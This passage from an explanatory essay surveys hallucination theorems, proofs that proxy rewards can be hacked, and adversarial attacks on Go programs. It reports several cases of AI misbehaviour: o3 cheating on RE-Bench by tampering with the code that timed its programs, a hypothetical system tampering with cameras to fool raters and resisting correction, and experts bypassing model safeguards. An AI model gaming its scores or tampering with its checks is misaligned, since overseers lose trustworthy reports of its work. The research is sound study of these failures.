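Logic puzzles are of the latter kind, since changing a single "not" produces a different puzzle. Industrial solvers nevertheless solve many puzzles with over a million variables, which engineers generate when they check chip and software designs. When a solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. This works well on puzzles from real designs, though nobody fully understands why. It can still fail on small puzzles. Asking whether 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, one to a hole, takes only 420 variables, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations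 of such puzzles, in the form that these solvers ordinarily produce, grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

Complexity theory has practical implications for the limits of AI, since online banking depends on problems that cryptographers choose because they are hard for anyone without the key. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far when it concludes that there are no such implications because the theory's results mostly concern fully general methods and ever larger problems. Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

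### A world in which every model is wrong

A language model hallucinates when it produces something plausible but false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a broader definition that allows them to prove a theorem. They assume that a computable function $f$ gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and count any other answer as a hallucination. Take any list of models $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ that a computer could generate, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. Number the questions $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, and let $f$ be a function whose answer to question $i$ differs from the answers of all models up to number $i$:

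$$f(s_i)\notin\{h_0(s_i),h_1(s_i),\dots,h_i(s_i)\}.$$

This is a diagonal construction, like the sequence built to differ from a predictor's predictions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later question. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, so there is a single function that all of these models get wrong.

The proof does not require $f$ to match the facts. Suppose question 5 is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the first six models all answer "fish". The "correct" answer could then be "mammal", or "101". The theorem shows that some such world exists for any list of models, but not that we live in it. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one. That would follow only if the answers to real questions depended on the models in this way. A few do, such as the answer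 to a question about what the model will reply. Every program also fails on some questions for a different reason, and a 2024 proof by Banerjee and colleagues uses the halting problem to construct such a case.

A model could answer all of these questions with "I don't know", but the definition counts that as a hallucination. Bowen Xu (2025) objects to this in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. Xu also points out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so enough training data could in theory contain every question with its answer. As with the table of halting programs, someone would still have to compile that data.

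The theorem also does not account for how often each question comes up. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) proves that if questions are drawn from a fixed distribution, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm.

Both theorems can be true of the same model. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first ten questions and wrong about all the others is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it answers fewer than one in a thousand of the questions people ask incorrectly. Real questions are far more varied, so covering 99.9 per cent of them might take more data than anyone could collect. A great many hallucinations may therefore remain in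 practice, and Suzuki and colleagues attribute these to the data or the algorithm.

Bowen Xu accepts their result for what he calls a closed world, where future questions come from the same distribution as the training data. In an open world, he argues, no amount of past data can guarantee correct answers, as Hume's argument about induction implies. Refusing every unfamiliar question isn't a solution, because a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1*2. A second model trained to detect errors would also face unfamiliar cases. Some errors are therefore inevitable in principle, but the argument doesn't establish whether they will affect one answer in ten or one in a billion.

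### How often a model has to guess

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derive a hallucination rate for calibrated models on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model is calibrated, roughly, if statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, drawn independently, and 150,000 of these are about people whose birthday it mentions only once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 15 per cent chance that it was the only one about that person. The next statement that somebody writes therefore has roughly a 15 per cent chance of being about someone new. (This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.) A calibrated model imitates the text, so about 15 per cent of the birthday statements it produces will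 also be about people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. It has to guess those dates, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. The share of its birthday statements that are false is then about

$$0.15\times\frac{364}{365}\approx 14.96\%.$$

In general, the hallucination rate of a calibrated model is close to the "missing mass", the total probability of statements absent from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result with an error term of order $Kn/|U|$. Here $n$ is the size of the training data, $|U|$ is the number of possible statements missing from it, and $K$ limits how many statements can be true. The estimate is therefore accurate when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and uninformative once $n$ exceeds about $|U|/K$.

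The theorem also assumes that all missing statements are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version lets these probabilities vary within limits. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums such as 14,159 + 26,535, which a model can work out without having seen the answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that answer questions. They show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. For facts that follow no pattern, the share that appear only once in the training data is again an approximate lower limit on the error rate after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

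These results don't prevent developers from building a model that hallucinates less. A model that replied "I don't know" about every birthday it hadn't learned would not invent any birthdays, though it would no longer be a calibrated imitation of its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would score $0.8-0.2\times 9=-1$ point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

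Abstaining can greatly reduce how often a model gives wrong answers. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the other 52 per cent.

NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) on a more recent test, in which seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, they gave wrong or outdated answers 14 per cent of the time. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit behind the test reported comparable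 results on the web version.

The share of facts seen once in training can't explain these figures, because election offices publish the answers and a chatbot with web access can look them up. Some of the wrong answers were once correct. Bowen Xu classes such errors as outdated knowledge, not hallucination, and a theorem about a fixed set of facts doesn't cover them.

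## Why almost every proxy reward can be hacked, and on which policies

The score on a test that encourages guessing is a proxy reward, and a model that gets better at the test may get worse at what people want. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for picking up power-ups learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost every proxy that differs from the true reward, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The result depends on which policies the proof covers.

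Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite order. They are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, including ties. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Two rewards are always unhackable if they are equivalent or if either is trivial. Designers would like a third kind of unhackable pair, in which the proxy is simpler than the true reward but still useful.

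Equivalent rewards, meaning those that rank policies the same way, can look quite different. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, and neither does adding a suitably calculated bonus for getting closer to a goal, provided the agent loses the bonus when it moves away.

### The cleaning robot with and without chance

Suppose again that the robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and that the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the true score is the proxy score plus 0 or 1 for the kitchen. A policy that is ahead on the proxy leads by at least one point, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead, so the true reward never reverses the proxy's ranking of two policies.

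When the robot can randomize its actions, a lead can be smaller than one point, and cleaning the kitchen can outweigh it. The pair is then hackable, as in the earlier example of a robot that cleaned the attic only half the time.

A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences in importance. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen and a proxy of [1, 1, 1], there is no reversal among the policies that don't involve chance. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy but loses by 2.5 to 3 on the true reward. Even in this simple house, a designer has to know the true reward fairly well to tell whether a proxy is safe.

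### Why small changes in behaviour are enough

The general proof depends on the fact that a policy's value, $J(\pi)$, is linear in what the agent does. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. For any non-trivial reward, the points with any given value form a flat surface, with higher values on one side and lower values on the other.

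Suppose the agent can adjust a policy slightly in any direction. Two flat surfaces pass through the policy's point, one on which the proxy is constant and one on which the true reward is constant. If the surfaces cross at an angle, they divide the surrounding points into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy is higher than at the starting point and the true reward is lower, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface.

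If two rewards with the same surface rise on opposite sides of it, every improvement in one lowers the other. If they rise on the same side, they rank all nearby policies identically and, because value is linear, all other policies too. So on any set with this kind of volume, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

In the cleaning robot example, one can find a policy change in the bad wedge by hand. If the robot starts with a policy that cleans each room half the time, cleaning the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the true score by 0.1.

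The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. It makes no further assumption about how the environment responds to the agent.

### Policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic

Skalse and colleagues show that the reversals still occur if we exclude bad policies, or policies too random for any sensible training method to produce. If a policy is comfortably within some margin of the best, so are all the policies that differ from it very slightly, so the set of near-optimal policies still has volume. The set of policies that take one action in each state with probability of at least, say, 95 per cent also has volume.

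The highest possible proxy score for the cleaning robot is 2. Compare two policies that come within 0.1 of it:

| Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | Never | 2 | 2 |
| 95% of the time | Always | Always | 1.95 | 2.95 |

Both policies are also nearly deterministic. The first scores slightly higher on the proxy, but the second is much better for the owner. A robot trained on this proxy won't necessarily neglect the kitchen, because a policy of always cleaning all three rooms also scores 2.

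### Why a finite list of policies is different

An agent that can choose only from a finite list of policies can't make small adjustments to its policy. Suppose we gradually change the true reward into its negative. Every strict ranking must eventually reverse, and two policies must tie before they swap places. At the first tie, no pair has swapped yet, but the new reward gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently. The new reward is therefore unhackable without being equivalent to the true one.

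This works only if some other policies are still ranked when the first tie occurs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that they may not be, and corrects the theorem. If the frequencies of all the policies lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and the reward becomes trivial. The simplest case is a list of two policies that differ in value. Any non-trivial proxy ranks one above the other, so it either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The original theorem allowed this case. The corrected version requires that the frequencies don't all lie on one line, which excludes very few lists of interest.

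The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the proxy a designer picks may still be hackable. For example, the proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable even when the robot has only eight policies to choose from.

A neural network also has a finite list of policies, because a computer stores its parameters with limited precision. But the list is so long, and neighbouring policies are so similar, that the first tie would come almost immediately. The theorem's proxy could then be nearly indistinguishable from the true reward, so it would not help someone who needs a simpler reward.

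### Two conditions that summaries leave out

The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper states that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards, which the paper's theorem allows for. For example, doubling the true reward gives a proxy that isn't constant and can't be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) has a different omission. It summarises the result as showing that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, without mentioning the set of policies. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] is a counterexample to that summary when the robot can't act randomly. The omission matters to anyone who hopes to make a system safe by restricting what it can do, because the theorem about finite sets of policies leaves that possibility open.

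### Reversals that training never reaches

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable when treated as a proxy for everything people value, which seems to imply that no narrow reward is safe to optimise. But the definition counts a reversal in either direction, including a policy that does badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change. Training on the dishwashing reward would miss that policy, but this is not a reason to worry about the training.

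Simple policies of this kind are more worrying. If one of them appears early in training, the proxy and the true reward may rise together for a while, which gives the designers confidence in the proxy. Further training then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions should weight each reversal by the probability that it occurs during training.

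They also stress that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues built nine proxies by hand and trained agents on them. The agents hacked five. All nine are presumably hackable under the theorem, so it can't explain why four weren't hacked.

### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy that works for the behaviour they have in mind. A traffic engineer might reward high average speed because, with ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter journeys. In the paper's experiments, agents controlling a few cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere.

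Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The negative of the true reward doesn't count as a proxy under this definition, whereas the older definition counts the two as a hackable pair.

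The theorem limits how badly things can go for a policy that stays close to the base. Let $p$ be the policy's improvement over the base on the proxy, and $q$ its improvement in truth, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(p-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the same share for the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ is zero if the two policies behave identically, and grows quickly if the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

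Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and a car stops on a ramp 10 per cent of the time under the new policy, compared with 0.1 per cent under the base policy. This change alone makes $\chi^2$ at least 9.8. The proxy would then have to improve by almost 1.9 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing but what the base policy sometimes does.

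Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty based on $\chi^2$. The numbers below are median true rewards over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed replaces journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | No political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
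| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Cost of insulin takes priority over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | A small reward model replaces a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Credit for standing where all the plants look wet | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

On every task, optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy, and adding the penalty produced a better one. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

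Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions, which can fail over many steps. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, yet the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty covers the unusual blood sugar levels as well as the doses.

### How true reward rises and then falls

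In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against a proxy reward. They used reward models, networks trained to predict people's ratings of a model's answers. One large reward model stood in for the true reward, and smaller ones trained on its ratings served as proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

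One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and let $d=\sqrt D$. The true score then changed by roughly

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. This rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Larger proxies generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

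A model with only five possible answers, from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is small enough to calculate exactly:

| Answer | Original probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With one sample, the average true reward is 0.31. It peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, which usually include the best answer, c, and no overrated ones. With 100 samples it falls to 0.29, lower than with one sample, although the average proxy reward rises to 0.95. The proxy's serious errors are on answers that the model originally gives only 4 per cent of the time, but 100 samples usually include at least one of them.

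Staying close to the original distribution limits how much the proxy's average error can change. If the errors all lie in a range of width $M$, the change is at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $D$ is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With four samples and errors between −0.1 and 0.1, the average error therefore changes by at most about 0.11. With 20 or more samples, the bound is larger than $M$ and so is no longer useful, because the average error can never change by more than $M$.

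The risk depends on which answers a method can reach and where the proxy is wrong, as well as on distance. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, one of which the proxy overrates. A method that moves a long way towards a different answer never increases the average error. Another method moves less than a twentieth as far, measured by $D$, but increases the average error because it moves towards the overrated answer.

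The same thing can happen without training. Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised a model's instructions. One revision added an instruction to use the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations then rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

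An error in a proxy reward has little effect on training if it concerns an answer the model almost never gives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on rewards. This method makes answers more likely if they score above the current average, but its effect on each answer is proportional to how often the model already gives that answer.

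Their theorem compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward, when the two differ only on a set of improbable answers. In a simplified model with a single prompt, let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the proxy, $B$ a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer, and $T$ the training time. The two trained models stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other, in the total probability that they shift between answers, if the initial probability of the misjudged answers is at most

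$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

This formalizes the idea that some reversals are unreachable, but the guarantee weakens very quickly with more training. With $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the misjudged answers can have a probability of at most about one in 2 million for $T=1$, and about one in 49 billion for $T=2$.

Shang and colleagues also show that training on a wrong reward can work better than training on the true one. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8, and all other answers earn −1. If the model initially gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer nearly certain and then stalls. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 makes training move directly towards the best answer.

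The altered reward and the true reward are a hackable pair. A model that always gives the mediocre answer gets a higher true reward than one that gives the best answer 1 per cent of the time and poor answers otherwise (0.8 against −0.98), but a lower altered reward (−1 against −0.98). So a hackable proxy can be a better training signal than the true reward.

An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, showed a similar effect. Each prompt set two constraints, and an answer counted as correct only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work well.

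For these reasons, it is hard to tell in advance whether a proxy will work well. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that were unlikely to do harm. The adjusted measure generally predicted training results better, but its correlation with those results was still below 0.4.

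### Training against the worst plausible reward

If a designer knows only how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, many different true rewards are possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation used above, the lowest true improvement consistent with the correlation is

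$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

With $r=0.8$, $p=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, this guarantees an improvement of 0.2, compared with 0.19 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The newer formula is a sharper estimate of the worst case, so it gives a better target for training. But the two formulas are positive in exactly the same cases, so the newer one doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

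Liu and colleagues report that their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. Two choices make this less conclusive. They couldn't know the correlation, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also left out runs in which an agent did something the base policy never does, and reported separately how often this happened. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for such behaviour, so the worst case there is unlimited.

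A designer can also try to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains an agent on the proxy and then collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. The method uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy, then retrains the agent and repeats the process. Where the proxy and the preferences conflict, it tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one. In the traffic task, for example, it could penalise blocked ramps and otherwise leave the reward for speed unchanged.

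The method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, and matched or beat the alternatives on tasks designed to provoke hacking. The preferences came from a simulation with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people overlook the problem.

### How often language models exploit their scores

In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 30.4 per cent of attempts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of attempts on a broader set of software tasks. One way it cheated was by tampering with the code that timed its programs. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench.

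These figures show that a single model's rate of reward hacking can vary more than fortyfold with the task. A single percentage for how often models hack rewards would therefore mean little without a description of the tasks and of what the model could see. The figures aren't an estimate for current models, because o3 is several generations old. METR measured behaviour during testing, and the rate during training could be different.

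### When the model of the world is wrong

An agent with exactly the right reward can still learn the wrong behaviour if it trains in an inaccurate simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to this case. Two models of an environment are exploitable if some policy is better than another according to the first model and worse according to the second.

The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly, because value isn't linear in the probabilities that a world model contains. But for any fixed model, value is a smooth function of the policy, a ratio of two polynomials. At each policy, we can therefore compare the directions in which value rises fastest under two models. If the directions differ, some small change in the policy raises value under one model and lowers it under the other. If they agree throughout a region, however small, the two models must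 rank all policies identically, because value is a ratio of polynomials. On any set of policies with volume, two non-trivial models are therefore either equivalent or exploitable. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

A finite set of policies no longer guarantees that some imperfect model is safe from exploitation. Suppose a light is red or green, with a matching button for each colour and a reward of 1 for pressing the right one. One policy always presses the matching button, another always presses the wrong one, and a third always presses red. However the light changes, the first earns the maximum and the second earns nothing. The third earns something in between, because the light is equally likely to start on either colour. All models of the light therefore rank these three policies identically, so every model is equivalent to the true one. No model can mislead the agent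 about these policies, but the example rules out a general theorem that every finite set of policies allows a safe imperfect model. Whether some simple condition would restore the guarantee is an open question.

Small errors in a model matter more the further ahead the agent plans. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step while it runs. One button is safe to press, the other has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine for good, and the simulation has the two the wrong way round. An agent trained in the simulation therefore learns to keep pressing the dangerous button. If it effectively plans 10 steps ahead, its expected total is 9.2 points, compared with 10 for the safe button. If it plans 100 steps ahead, the totals are about 50 and 100.

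The paper derives a "safe horizon" from this relationship. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any state and action. The two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions if the planning horizon is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

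For $\varepsilon=1$, an error of 1 per cent allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Because the error $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, a learned model that is completely wrong about a single action has a safe horizon of only two steps, even if it is excellent elsewhere.

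## When adversaries and optimisers search for the worst case

A failure that happens once in a million tries is rare only if nobody tries very often. If each of $n$ independent tries fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a thousand tries have about a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one failure. For ten million tries, the chance is 99.995 per cent. A service that answers ten million requests a day would therefore fail almost every day, even if no user was looking for the failure.

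A search that gets feedback needs far fewer tries. Suppose a system fails only when 20 yes-or-no settings all have particular values. There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so random settings cause the failure about once in a million tries. But a tester who can see how many settings already have the dangerous value can change one setting at a time, undo any change that lowers the number, and reach the failure in at most 21 tries. A tester who sees only whether the system failed, and has no idea which combination is dangerous, needs about half a million tries on average. Encryption relies on this difference. A correct key exists, but there are far too many keys to try, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was.

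Training finds the errors in a proxy reward because it is a search with feedback. Someone who writes a program to defeat a known checker hardly needs to search. The best-studied deliberate search for failures is in the board game Go.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, a program that learned Go mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to compute perfect play, so KataGo was bound to have weak spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to find them.

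The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's parameters. An adversary that loses every game gets little feedback, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions, and then let KataGo look further ahead.

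Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even when the unpatched KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

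This adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

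Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's strength is an average over games against itself and against ordinary opponents, who don't try to produce these positions. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached one.

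### Defences that stop only the known attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way. The program soon became almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against a defended version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

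Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions with this defence and tested two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the flaw came from the convolutional network's reliance on local patterns. New adversaries beat all three:

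| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other adversaries used new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over to the next.

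The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the arms race won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. (The 42 per cent in the next row belongs to another adversary, which had much more training.) Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Losing positions would still exist, but finding them, like finding an encryption key, would take too much computing.

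Developers of language models also train attacking and defending models against each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this raised the defender's resistance almost steadily on tests kept out of the training. That is encouraging, but the Go defences also looked good until somebody trained a new adversary against the finished program.

The time human experts need to get around a system's safeguards is another measure of how hard the search is. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

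### When to assume the worst

Arguments about AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes several reasons for doing this. One is that something may be optimising against you. Suppose ten people check the plans of an AI system that is searching for a harmful plan they will approve. The risk then depends on whether such a plan exists and whether the system can find it, so it helps little that only a tiny share of possible plans are harmful.

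Training a network is different because training doesn't search for a dangerous system. If half the systems it might produce are safe, the developers have an even chance of getting a safe one. So the argument should be about how common dangerous systems are, as in the dispute over counting arguments for scheming. Shlegeris admits confusing the two situations until the day before writing the essay.

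Worst-case thinking can also help people decide where to direct their effort, whether or not the worst happens. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay adds that the worst case is often far simpler to think about than a realistic one.

Effort also makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely. If the chance of success $P$ follows a logistic curve, a little extra progress raises $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$. This product is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when $P$ is 99 per cent. Someone who expects success should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and someone who expects failure should work on better ones.

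Unlikely problems can also add up. If a project can fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one happens is 9.5 per cent.

### Christiano's method and its critics

In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how he routinely uses worst-case reasoning to try to avoid training an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, looks for any plausible story in which it produces such a system, and repairs or abandons the method if he finds one.

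In one of Christiano's examples, an AI system predicts what cameras would record if it carried out various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos people would rate highly. The system might then find a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras so that they show something attractive. Christiano doesn't know how likely this is, but he looks for another method because he knows of nothing that rules it out.

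He gives several reasons why this might be easier than studying how a method behaves in practice. Thinking of one failure takes less time than characterising typical behaviour, toy cases are enough, and a method that survives doesn't depend on a forecast of what future AI will be like. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent.

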